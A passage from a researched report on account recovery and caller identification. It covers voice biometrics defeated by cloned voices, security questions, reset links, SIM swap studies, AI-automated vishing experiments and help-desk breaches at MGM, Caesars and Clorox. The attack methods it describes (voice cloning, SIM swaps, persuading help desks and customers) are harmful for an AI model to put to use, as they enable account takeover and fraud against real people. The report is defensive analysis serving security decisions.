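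Few services go this far, mainly because of account recovery. In a survey of 118 professionals with field experience, reported in *Challenges with Passwordless FIDO2 in an Enterprise Setting* (2023), over 60% picked account recovery as a gap. For *Why Aren’t We Using Passkeys?* (2024), Lassak, Pan and colleagues interviewed 28 security chiefs, login managers and technical experts at companies with and without passwordless login. Recovery was again among the main obstacles, along with inconvenience, technical problems, regulation and company culture.

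Bicakci and Uzunay (2022), in *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?*, give a commercial reason why websites keep weaker login methods. An employer can impose a strict login on its staff, but a shop that does so may lose impatient customers to a competitor. They also consider the usual advice, to register several devices, neither practical nor cheap. They say many websites therefore use weaker two-factor methods for account recovery. This saves the cost of a separate recovery process, but it lets an attacker choose the weaker method on the login page.

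Many mail servers encrypt messages when they can and send them unencrypted when the attempt fails, because their operators value delivery over secrecy. An attacker who can make the encryption fail gets the plain text. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a survey that found evidence of corrupted encryption requests at more than 41,000 mail servers. A login that offers a texted code whenever the passkey fails also falls back to a weaker method.

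Ulqinaku and colleagues argue that manual recovery cannot scale to millions of users. Whether it can depends on how much each user is worth to the service. Suppose 1% of users a year lose every device they can log in with, and each recovery takes a trained employee half an hour. A bank with 5 million customers would need about 15 full-time staff, which it could probably afford. A free email provider with a billion users would need almost 3,000. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a bank has a weaker excuse than an email provider for keeping weaker login methods as alternatives.

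Winterford suggests that organisations which still need weaker methods should limit them to specific low-risk uses and add other safeguards. For example, Ruth's bank could accept a texted code to show her balance, but not to add a passkey or release the large transfer that the selfie was meant to protect.

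## When a caller's voice no longer proves identity

An impostor phoning a bank that identifies callers by voice has an obvious reason to imitate a customer's voice. Banks adopted voice checks because customers can't easily use a passkey during an ordinary phone call, and because the checks spared them a string of security questions. Voice-cloning software has removed much of the protection these checks gave, but a bank that drops them may go back to asking the questions.

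### From a phone call to a score

A voice check compares the caller with a voiceprint, a mathematical summary of how the customer speaks. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes how this worked in Voice ID, a product that Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, ran for call centres until May 2026:

1. On the first call, an agent confirms the customer's identity by other means, such as her mother's maiden name or a texted code.
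2. The software collects 30 seconds of her speech, leaving out silences, and turns it into a voiceprint that reflects features such as pitch, rhythm and loudness. She doesn't have to repeat a set phrase.
3. On a later call, it collects another 10 seconds while she explains what she wants, and makes a second voiceprint.
4. It compares the two and accepts her if the score reaches a threshold. AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration* let each call centre set this threshold between 0 and 100.

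In many research systems, a neural network produces the voiceprint as a list of several hundred numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of two lists:

score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in each list and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their direction counts. Suppose voiceprints had just two numbers, and Ruth's was (3, 4). If a later call gave (4, 3), the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. A stranger whose speech gave (4, −3) would score 0.

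This score measures how much the caller sounds like Ruth, which used to be good evidence that she was speaking. Cloning software has changed that, because it learns from recordings of her to produce speech with the same features, so a good clone also scores highly. Voice ID had a separate test for synthetic speech, but it ran only if the call centre had also switched on fraud detection.

The voiceprint is also no more reliable than the check in step 1. If Ruth has never enrolled, an impostor who knows her mother's maiden name may be able to enrol his own voice as hers, and the bank's software would then accept him and reject her.

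### Clones against the matching software

In 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, cloned his own voice and used it to get into his Lloyds Bank account by phone. According to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, he needed five minutes of recorded speech and a free service from ElevenLabs. He got access to his balance and a list of recent transactions. Ruth's bank asked her for the amount of a recent payment before it reset her login, and an impostor who got as far as Cox did could get that amount from the list.

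One success on his own account shows the attack was possible, but not how often it works. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured this with 50 Mandarin speakers. They trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of each person's speech and used each system to generate another 20 minutes in that person's voice. They then tested the cloned speech on a speaker-matching model set to accept only 1 stranger in 10,000.

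| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful system got through more than 4,000 times as often as a stranger would. Raising the threshold enough to stop most Bert-VITS2 clones would also turn away many real customers. Hong and colleagues put the typical score for two genuine recordings of one person at 0.6 to 0.8, and the average Bert-VITS2 clone scores within that range.

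These percentages may not carry over to a bank. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues call their target commercial, but they built it themselves from a published research design and did not test it over telephone lines. An impostor might also have less than the 20 minutes of speech per person that they used, although they list cloning tools that need two minutes or less.

### Detecting synthetic speech

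A bank can add a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech, so that a cloned voice has to pass both checks. Hong and colleagues tested such a detector and reported its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set to miss fakes as often as it wrongly flags genuine recordings. The rate was 0.83% on speech from the three cloning systems used to train the detector, and 24.84% on 326 clips, about half of them from eight newer systems absent from the training data.

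If the two programs' errors were independent, the best clones would pass both about 0.7% of the time when the detector has been trained on speech from the cloning system, and about 21% of the time when it hasn't. In the second case, the bank would also wrongly flag a quarter of its real customers. Background noise raised the detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training it on noisy recordings reduced the rate to 2.55%.

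Other tests have found the same weakness with unfamiliar fakes. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a test in which leading detectors' scores on a standard performance measure fell by about half on fakes that circulated in 2024. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so a halved score means the detectors did about as well as guessing. Broader training data helps. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), it raised the detection rate for one commercial voice service's fakes from 76.48% to 91.94% on 5,000 clips in English and Chinese.

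The best commercial detectors improved quickly during 2026. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports results from a test run by Podonos, a company that keeps the correct answers private. The test uses 4,524 short English clips, half of them real. The leader misclassified 1.95% of clips in May and 0.07% in October. The other commercial products were between 71.27% and 99.56% accurate, and nine of the eleven free systems did little better than chance.

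Selvarajan and his co-authors work for the company that came first, and vendors see their own scores before deciding whether to publish them. The real speech comes from well-known public collections, which a detector may have been trained on. The clips are studio recordings. Podonos has prepared versions that imitate landline and mobile calls, but had published no results for them by October. Those results would matter to a bank because detectors often lose accuracy with the noise and compression of real calls, according to *The voice fraud threat to banking* by Goldstein and Sattar (2026), who both work for a company that sells fraud detection.

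The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of missed clones. Goldstein and Sattar cite an estimate that about one banking call in 750 raises a suspicion of fraud. Pindrop, a large supplier, flagged 6.2% of real speech in the Podonos test and missed 3.7% of fakes. If a bank got 750,000 calls, 1,000 of them from impostors with clones, Pindrop would at those rates catch 963 impostors and wrongly flag about 46,400 customers, or 48 for every impostor caught. The October leader would wrongly flag about 750 customers and catch nearly every clone, if telephone audio were as easy to classify as studio audio. Staff can't reliably sort the flagged calls by ear, since listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) correctly judged only 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of genuine ones.

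### NIST's ban and the suppliers' withdrawal

Under NIST's July 2025 rule, a voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used" for login, with no exceptions. Temoshok and colleagues give no separate reason for treating voices more strictly than faces, but their general objections to biometrics fit voices well. One is that few systems can cancel a stolen biometric the way a service cancels a password. Cancelling a voiceprint would not help much anyway, because a new voiceprint of the same person would still match a clone of their voice. Private banks do not have to follow the NIST rule.

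Amazon had already decided to stop offering voice authentication. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) announced that Voice ID would accept no new customers after 20 May 2025 and would shut down a year later. AWS gave no reason beyond saying it had decided "after careful consideration". It suggested replacing Voice ID with a texted PIN or with products from Pindrop, which also offers voice authentication.

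Google left the voice biometrics market more quietly. Google Cloud had launched its product, Speaker ID, to spare callers tedious phone menus. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, reports that Google removed all mention of Speaker ID from its website in July 2025, but includes no explanation from the company.

The explanations in circulation for the two companies' departure come from consultants. Matt Smallman told Mitchell that both sold cheap products without the fraudster watchlists and synthetic speech detection that big banks need, and that the growing risk of an embarrassing failure made it easier to leave. He isn't quite right about Amazon, whose documentation describes both features. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, Simon Marchand, another consultant, blames too little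 investment and expertise. If the consultants are right, cloning was only part of the reason, and the departure is weak evidence about how well voice checks work.

Microsoft, however, is adding a new voice check to its call-centre software. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), an August notice to customers, announces a public preview on 31 August, and a Microsoft notice issued a day earlier gave 15 September as the general release date. The check can work alongside one-time passwords and security questions. Microsoft bought Nuance, the dominant supplier, in 2022, and Smallman expected Nuance's voice product to change beyond recognition or disappear within five years.

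### Who still checks voices

British banks still use the technology. On 20 May 2026, NatWest changed its legal basis for handling biometric data such as voice and face recognition from customers' consent to "legitimate interests", according to Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users*. The bank said the technology would work as before. Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, can verify callers by voice, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a ruling on a customer's complaint. BISI's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* lists the UK tax authority, HMRC, as a user. More than a year after Cox's experiment, Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* reported plans for a new system in Ireland.

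Call centres that relied on Amazon's product had to stop using it in May 2026, although any that switched to Pindrop may just have changed supplier. A full list of users would be hard to compile because banks keep their security arrangements private, which the ombudsman in the Halifax case thought reasonable.

### The return of the security question

Voice checks improved on the security questions they replaced. AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID is now generally available* (2021) presented the product as an alternative to asking callers for their date of birth or social security number. HSBC UK (2021) credited its voice check, which had 2.8 million active users, with stopping almost £249 million of attempted theft in a year and halving telephone fraud.

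That second figure is hard to interpret. The press release applies the 50% fall to attempted fraud in one sentence and to reported fraud in another. The figure covers a pandemic year, when customers and criminals both changed their habits, and the release gives no comparison with customers who hadn't enrolled. HSBC UK also wrote that fraudsters can steal personal information but "can't replicate someone's voice". The check was therefore catching thieves who had bought or guessed a customer's details and spoke in their own voices. Many thieves may still work that way, and they come prepared for security questions.

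Security questions have well-documented weaknesses. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, a 2015 paper by Joseph Bonneau and colleagues at Google, analysed hundreds of millions of security questions and answers. An attacker could have guessed the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users on the first try, and the birthplace of 39% of Korean-speaking users within ten tries. Yet 40% of English-speaking users in the US couldn't remember their own answers when they needed them. Some people had given false answers to be safer, but they tended to choose the same ones, which made guessing easier.

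Those guesses assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the particular customer, but data breaches have since given attackers personal details about many customers. In May 2015 the US tax agency, the IRS, announced that criminals had used personal data from elsewhere to answer the questions protecting taxpayers' records. They had succeeded in about 100,000 of roughly 200,000 attempts. Two years later, a breach at the credit agency Equifax exposed the names, birth dates and social security numbers of about 147 million people. Ruth can't change her date of birth after a breach the way she can change a password.

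Language models make the remaining research cheaper. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zürich had models infer details such as age, location and place of birth from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human researchers. They didn't test facts like a mother's maiden name, and they scored the answers against other people's judgements. But models have improved greatly since then and can now search the web, so an impostor no longer has to do this work by hand for each customer.

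The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and other benefits. Its *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) links about 40% of fraud involving redirected payments to phone calls asking the agency to change a recipient's bank details, and concludes that asking callers identifying questions is "no longer enough to prevent fraud". Other institutions still rely on such questions. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes how a New Zealand bank asked a long-standing customer four questions in August 2025, and she failed the check.

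### Keep the voiceprint or drop it?

The answer depends on what a bank would use instead and how many impostors use clones. In an invented example, thieves who have bought Ruth's details answer the bank's questions correctly 30% of the time, while the voice check admits 1% of thieves who use their own voice and 60% of those who use a clone.

| What the bank requires | Thief using his own voice | Thief using a clone |
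|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 30% | 30% |
| Voice only | 1% | 60% |
| Both | 0.3% | 18% |

A bank that replaces the voice check with questions weakens its security unless at least 49% of its impostors use clones. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share. Goldstein and Sattar write that many institutions still see cloned-voice fraud as an emerging threat. The share is probably highest among thieves who target wealthy customers, because those thieves have the most reason to prepare. Requiring both checks is more secure than using questions alone, whatever the share.

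But requiring both has drawbacks. A customer with a cold or a bad line may fail, the bank has to store sensitive biometric data, and a match may make an agent less careful. The last problem matters most because a match is now much weaker evidence than it was. If the software accepts 95% of genuine customers and 1% of thieves using their own voices, a match multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 95. If all the thieves use clones and 60% of the clones pass, a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

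In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, the analyst Tiffani Montez recommends monitoring voice alongside other signals, such as how a customer types. Based on the arithmetic, a bank can treat a voice mismatch as a reason for more checks, but it should not drop any other check because of a match. A bank that hasn't bought a voice system has less reason to buy one now, because it could spend the money on a check that voice cloning doesn't affect.

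### What each replacement demands of an impostor

If Ruth still has her phone, the bank's agent can send a request to the phone on record, asking her to approve the call in the bank's app. Once she unlocks the app, the phone confirms her answer with a stored key, much as it does with a passkey. An impostor with a perfect copy of her voice can't pass this check unless he also has her unlocked phone or persuades her to approve his request.

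The impostor is more likely to try persuading Ruth. He could phone her while on the line to the bank, pose as its fraud department and tell her to tap "approve". Smallman considers scam calls to customers the biggest danger from synthetic speech, ahead of attacks on voice checks. The bank can make this trick harder by stating in the request what is happening, for example that someone claiming to be Ruth has phoned to change her address. It can also let customers start the call from inside the app after a normal login, so an impostor has no request to trigger.

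Another option is to check the number the customer is calling from. FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever* describes combining this check with a voice match. Callers can fake the number that appears, so the protection depends on what the phone company can confirm. Smallman complains that phone companies don't give businesses the data that would show which device is really calling.

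| Check during a call | What an impostor needs | How AI helps him | Works without the customer's phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questions | Her personal details | Finds and assembles them | Yes |
| Voiceprint | A recording of her and cloning software | Produces the voice | Yes |
| Registered phone number | Her phone line, or a convincing fake of her number | Little | No |
| Texted code | Her messages, or her help | Can make the call that persuades her | No |
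| Approval in the app | Her unlocked phone, or her help | Can make the call that persuades her | No |

The last column shows why the weakest checks remain in use. When Ruth left her phone on the train and called from her sister's, only questions or a voiceprint would have worked. AI also weakens these two checks most directly. A bank that uses app approval for ordinary calls can still let a caller in Ruth's position open a recovery request with her voice and a few facts, as long as it requires a stronger check before changing her login.

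## Reset links and codes sent to email or phone

A bank that wants more than a voice and a few facts before it changes a login often sends a link or code to an email address or phone number it already has on record. Most websites do this without any conversation. A cloned voice or face doesn't help an impostor here, because nobody sees or hears the customer. But the method only shows that someone can read messages sent to that address or number, and that person might not be the customer.

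### From "forgot your password?" to a new one

Suppose Ruth forgets her password for an online shoe shop, clicks "forgot your password?" and types in her email address. Anyone who knows the address could do the same, so the request doesn't prove that it came from Ruth. A careful shop gives the same reply whether or not the address belongs to a customer, so that strangers can't use the page to find out who shops there.

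The shop then looks up the contact details in her account. Many services let the person choose between email and text, which helps an impostor who has access to only one of them. The method is safe only if the service sends the message to contact details it stored before the request, never to an address included in the request. Meta has had trouble with misdirected reset links, a case that fits better under AI support assistants.

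Next, the shop generates a long random value, stores it with an expiry time, and emails Ruth a link that contains it. Some services instead send a six-digit code, which has only a million possible values, so they have to limit guesses. A stranger who gets five tries has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code.

Finally, Ruth sets a new password and the link stops working. A careful shop also logs out every device that used the old password and sends a notice to her other contact details, in case somebody else made the change.

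An impostor talking to Ruth can exploit a reset code more easily than a reset link. If he requests a reset and she carelessly clicks the link, the page for choosing a new password opens in her browser, and he gains nothing unless she forwards the message to him. With a six-digit code, the page for entering it is on his screen, and she only has to read him the digits.

A shop that sends a reset link or code can't tell who uses it. It could be a partner who knows the PIN to the customer's phone, a former employer who still controls her old work email address, or the next owner of her phone number, since mobile carriers give abandoned numbers to new customers. In 2021, Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton University checked 259 numbers that two US carriers were offering to new customers and found that 171 were still linked to existing accounts on popular websites. Anyone who received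 one of those numbers could get the previous owner's codes without deceiving anybody.

Ruth's airline, photo storage and electricity supplier usually send their reset links to the same mailbox. Whoever controls it can see from old messages which services she uses and request a link from each in turn. Account access graphs show these connections. They also show why the shop can do little to strengthen its own reset, which is only as safe as her email provider's login and recovery.

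### What 71 websites did when the second factor was gone

Two-factor authentication should limit the damage. A thief who gets into Ruth's email can reset her password, but he still lacks the code from the app on her phone. That protection is lost if the website will remove the second factor for anyone who emails from the address on her account.

Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer two-factor authentication. Of these, 491 told users who had lost their second factor to contact support, 451 relied on backup codes that users save in advance, and 321 published nothing about recovery. Although 179 sites accepted a hardware security key at login, none listed one as a way to recover an account.

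They then opened free accounts on 71 sites in August and September 2022. On each site, they turned on the first form of two-factor authentication offered, waited a week, and tried to get in without the second factor. If the site had no automatic recovery procedure, they wrote to support, saying they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They still had the password and access to the mailbox.

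They regained 37 accounts and lost 30, and four sites never replied. For 26 of the 37, access to the mailbox was enough. Four sites let them in immediately without asking any questions. At ten sites, the same ten mentioned earlier for weak recovery, the deciding evidence was knowledge of the account, such as the date they had created it or their internet provider. Some of these facts are easy to find in the mailbox.

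On two sites meant for business teams, support asked the account's owner to approve the request. Each account had only one user, so the message went to the same mailbox, and the researchers approved their own request.

The sites' stated policies were a poor guide to what their staff did. Nine sites let the researchers back in after warning that they would not, while the researchers permanently lost six accounts without any warning. They had saved backup codes for 39 accounts and never claimed to have lost the codes, yet they regained 22 of those accounts without using one. Some staff handed over barely used accounts because they thought it would do no harm, while others refused because the owner could just open a new one.

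An attacker would have needed the password as well, but on most sites they could get it through the mailbox. The accounts were new and nearly empty, which is the main reason for caution, since staff might be stricter with an account that has years of purchases behind it. However, 42 of the 71 sites were of no practical use without payment details, and the researchers regained half of their accounts on those. The sample left out banks and sites that demand an identity document at sign-up, so it is weak evidence about Ruth's bank. The tests are also four years old. Amft and colleagues told every site about the study afterwards, and some may have changed their procedures.

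Three sites imposed a wait of 3 to 14 days and sent repeated warnings to the account's email address, where an attacker with access to the mailbox would also see them.

### Recovery for accounts that have no password

An account that uses only a passkey has no password to reset, so recovery has to end with a new key. Kunke, Wiefling and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication*, compared 12 ways to recover such accounts, using 23 criteria from earlier research that cover ease of use, cost and compatibility, and security. They reasoned about the methods and did not test them with users.

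One-time codes did well on convenience because users have nothing to remember and the codes work in any browser, since the website only needs a text box. But they failed the phishing-resistance criterion, so a service that uses them for recovery gives up the passkey's main advantage. A service that uses backup passwords brings back what the passkey was meant to replace.

A second security key, which the FIDO Alliance recommends, resists phishing just as well as the first, but keeping one takes work. Someone with 100 accounts has to register the spare key 100 times and, after losing the main key, remove the lost key from all 100 accounts. Kunke and colleagues were more hopeful about schemes that copy keys between a person's devices or prepare a backup device in advance, though several of these existed only as proposals.

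Synchronised passkeys have since made it common to copy keys between devices, so people no longer have to register each device separately. But a cloud provider that restores a customer's account on the basis of a texted code reintroduces the weakness that Kunke and colleagues found in codes.

### Moving a phone number to another SIM

A texted code goes to whichever phone holds the customer's number. The carrier links that number to a SIM, the chip or built-in electronic equivalent that identifies a subscriber to the network. When a customer loses a phone, the carrier moves the number to a new SIM. In a SIM swap attack, an impostor persuades the carrier to move the customer's number to his own SIM, and the customer's calls and texts then arrive on his phone.

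Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested how hard it was to get a carrier to move a phone number to a new SIM. They opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers, used them for at least a week, and had research assistants phone customer service between May and July 2019. The assistants played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and number, and said that their SIM seemed faulty and they had a new one to try. When they couldn't answer a question, they claimed to have forgotten or gave a wrong answer.

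| Carrier | Numbers moved, out of 10 | What got the caller through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Latest payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), latest payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing: the agent skipped the check |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing: the agent skipped the check |

In total, 39 of the 50 requests succeeded. A caller could fail several questions and still get through by passing one. Most callers got through on two badly chosen checks, which asked about the customer's payment and call records. Outsiders can add entries to these records without logging in, so a correct answer may show only that the caller created the entry. One AT&T agent also told the caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer.

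This result had a large effect on policy. In 2021 the acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, cited it as proof that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the country succeed. That overstates the result, because the 39 calls concerned prepaid test accounts, and prepaid plans made up about a fifth of US connections. In December 2019 Lee and colleagues also tried one contract account at each of the three big carriers. They saw hints of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to draw a conclusion.

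Their findings about websites do not depend on the carriers. They examined 145 websites that use texted or phoned codes. On 17 of them, a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account, because the site sent both the password reset and the second factor to the same number. Seven sites had signed users up for texted codes without telling them, in some cases while the user was setting up a stronger method.

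### What carriers have changed since

T-Mobile told Lee and colleagues in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. On 15 November 2023 the FCC adopted new rules, which cite their study more than 50 times by the researchers' own count. The rules, published that December (FCC, 2023), require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any such request. HWG's *New rules for SIM change and number port out requests* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that carriers must offer an account lock, train their staff and have a procedure for failed authentication attempts, and that the rules also cover prepaid plans and resellers.

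The FCC indefinitely delayed the parts of its SIM swap rules that involve collecting information, since these needed a separate government review. Carriers had until 8 July 2024 to comply with the rest. According to American Legal Blogger's *FCC grants partial waiver of SIM swap port out fraud compliance deadlines* (2024), trade groups asked in June to push every deadline back to March 2025 or later, and the FCC granted part of the request.

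Lawsuits have also put pressure on the carriers. In March 2025, a law firm made public a $33 million arbitration award against T-Mobile over a SIM swap that let thieves take $37 million in cryptocurrency from one customer, according to SlashGear's *There's A Reason T-Mobile Didn't Want Customers To See This Court Document*.

*T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that, according to the carrier, successful attacks on its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022. A percentage without counts is hard to check, and 2022 was an unusually bad starting point. Krebs on Security (2023) described criminal groups that advertised T-Mobile SIM swaps in chat channels and announced when the company had cut off their access to its employee tools. T-Mobile also reports a 99% fall in cases where phishing exposed an employee's login, which would close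 off that source of swaps. The decline is probably real, but some of it may have little to do with how well agents identify callers.

The carrier's customer service is another identity check between an impostor and Ruth's bank account, and the bank doesn't control it. The callers in 2019 didn't need to imitate anyone's voice. A cloned voice would help an impostor now if the carrier uses voiceprints, or if an agent would otherwise notice that a caller claiming to be an elderly woman sounds like a young man. It wouldn't help against a PIN, or against a lock that only the customer can remove from within her account. But the carrier also has a procedure for customers who have forgotten their PIN, and the agent handling it may again have little to go on except a voice.

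Another change would remove the code. Telecompaper's *Aduna progresses phone number-based user security with major US mobile carriers* describes a plan by Aduna, a joint venture of Ericsson and twelve operators, to supply AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon with number verification. A bank asks the carrier to confirm that the phone in use holds the registered number, so Ruth receives nothing to read out to a caller. A SIM swap still defeats this check, because the carrier would then confirm the impostor's phone. The bank would also have to check whether the number had recently moved to a new SIM and, if so, refuse to rely on it for a while.

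### Phone calls that ask for the code

An impostor who can't access Ruth's messages can request a reset, then phone her pretending to be from the bank's fraud department and ask for the code she has just received. He would use the same pretense to make her tap "approve".

Criminals automated these calls before language models could converse well. In 2024 three men pleaded guilty in Britain to running OTP.Agency, a subscription service that placed automated calls to get one-time codes out of bank customers. The National Crime Agency estimated that the service's users had targeted more than 12,500 people between September 2019 and March 2021. A recorded voice can only follow its script, and hesitant customers hang up, but a language model can answer their questions.

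In the 2024 paper *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Richard Fang, Dylan Bowman and Daniel Kang connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a voice interface and a web browser and had it carry out whole scams, including getting login details and codes from the victim and using them on real websites. It succeeded in 36% of attempts overall, at about 75 cents per successful scam. The researchers played the victims themselves and cooperated, so the success rate measures whether the software could do the job, not how many people would fall for it.

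João Figueiredo and colleagues tested persuasion in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. Their software phoned 240 people recruited online to play employees of an invented company, and 52% revealed sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. People playing a role with no money at stake are probably less careful than customers protecting their savings. Both experiments used models now more than two years old, so the limits they found in the software no longer apply.

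Even if only one person in a hundred fell for a 75-cent call, an attacker would pay $75 for each mailbox, which is cheap because the mailbox can be used to reset the victim's other accounts.

Criminals also appear to use synthetic voices to get into accounts. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior US officials since April, to gain access to the recipients' personal accounts. The FBI did not say how many victims there were, and a voice message is simpler than a conversation. Fully automated calls would be hard to count anyway, because victims who thought the caller was a person would report an ordinary phone scam.

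As with approval requests in the app, it helps if the message states what the code does, for example that it will let someone replace Ruth's password. But even a clear warning gives weak protection if the caller has already prepared her for it. A link removes more of the risk because she has no digits to read out.

### When a link or code is enough

For the shoe shop, an emailed link is still the best choice. The shop has only ever known Ruth's email address, so all it can check is whether the person asking can read messages sent there. Amft and colleagues make a similar point about websites that ask for a passport during recovery. If an account holds only a name and an email address, staff have little to compare the passport with. The link also takes the decision away from support agents, whom an AI caller could approach repeatedly.

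Email has an advantage over text messages because Ruth can protect her mailbox with a passkey and choose a provider with strict account recovery, which makes every link sent there safer. She can lock her phone number, but the lock works only if the carrier's staff enforce it.

Banks, employers and companies that store other people's passkeys should treat a link or code as one proof among several. An email could let Ruth replace a forgotten password, but it should not also remove her second factor, as it did on many of the 71 sites. A spare security key kept at home adds much more protection than a texted code, which adds little to an emailed link if both arrive on the same phone.

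Account recovery is hardest for email providers, because they can't send a reset link to the mailbox the customer is locked out of. They can only send it to a phone number or to a second mailbox, whose provider has the same problem.

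## Help desks that reset access over the phone

Employers, like email providers, can't rely on emailing a reset link, because an employee who can't log in usually can't read her work email either. Most large organisations therefore run an IT help desk that staff can phone, where agents can reset a login while the caller waits.

### What the agent sees and can change

Suppose someone phones a company's help desk, claims to be an employee named Daniel, and says his new phone won't work with the login app. The company has 20,000 staff and pays a contractor to answer these calls. The agent's screen shows Daniel's job title, office, manager, employee number, phone number and registered login methods. The agent has never met Daniel and doesn't know what he sounds like.

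A help desk agent can only ask questions whose answers are on the screen. Anyone with a copy of the staff directory or a stolen payroll file can answer them, and a manager's name is often on a professional networking site. An impostor can also learn the questions in advance. In July 2025 the FBI and agencies in several other countries updated a joint advisory on Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking hackers. The advisory describes the group's members phoning help desks several times to learn how a company handles resets, then calling to ask for one.

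If the answers satisfy the agent, he can set a temporary password, delete Daniel's login methods, change the phone number that receives Daniel's codes, or issue a passcode for setting up a new login method. Microsoft calls its version a Temporary Access Pass. An administrator can set it to last from ten minutes to 30 days, and whoever holds it can use it to register a passkey.

A phone call can defeat a passkey without breaking it, because the help desk agent can edit the server's list of verifiers, the keys that match employees' passkeys. Once the agent has removed Daniel's verifier and the impostor has added his own, Daniel can no longer log in with his phone, and the impostor's phone satisfies the company's strictest login policy. Two-factor authentication fails too, because one agent can replace both factors during the same call. Most large companies use a single login for email, chat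 and shared files, so the impostor gets access to all of them.

### The agent's side of the call

Call centres commonly judge staff by how long their calls last, how often they solve the problem on the first call, and how callers rate them. A quick reset improves all three measures, even when the caller is an impostor.

As in telephone banking, most callers who seem suspicious are genuine. An agent who refuses a real finance director about to board a plane will hear about it that afternoon, but may never find out that he let an impostor in. Impostors also have the most reason to imitate senior staff, whose accounts are the most valuable and whom agents least want to annoy.

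Under pressure, help desk agents may skip checks that their employer has written down, as some carriers' agents did in the SIM swap study by Lee and colleagues.

### MGM, Caesars and a gang's own story

The best-known help-desk intrusion is poorly documented. In September 2023 hackers broke into MGM Resorts, the casino company, and disrupted its hotels for days. That October, MGM told the US securities regulator that the attack would reduce its quarterly earnings by about $100 million and that the hackers had taken customers' personal data. MGM did not explain in the filing how they got in. In the popular account, a hacker found an employee on LinkedIn and persuaded the help desk in ten minutes. That account comes from a social media post by vx-underground, a group that collects malware, which was repeating a claim by the criminals. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether there was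 such a call or, if there was, which check the agent skipped.

Other records from the same weeks make the story plausible. On 31 August, Okta warned that callers had been persuading several American customers' help desks to reset all second authentication factors for their most privileged users. Two weeks later Caesars, a rival casino company, told the regulator that its breach began with a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support contractor. Neither company reported a cloned voice.

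In a criminal complaint unsealed in September 2025, US prosecutors allege that hackers phoned the federal courts' help desk in January 2025, got a password reset, and then reached a magistrate judge's account.

### Clorox and the password that an agent read out

Clorox, which makes cleaning products, has published much more about its August 2023 breach because it is suing Cognizant, the IT company it paid for a decade to run its service desk. The desk handled both password and two-factor resets. Clorox filed the case in the Superior Court of California on 22 July 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*.

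The complaint includes partial transcripts of the calls. In one, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offers to provide one. The agents in the transcripts don't ask for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox alleges that they reset one employee's password and second factor, then did so later that day for another employee, who worked in IT security.

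Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes Clorox's procedure for such calls. Agents were supposed to send callers to a self-service identity tool called MyID. If that didn't work, they were to ask for the manager's name and the caller's user name, and email both the employee and the manager after the reset.

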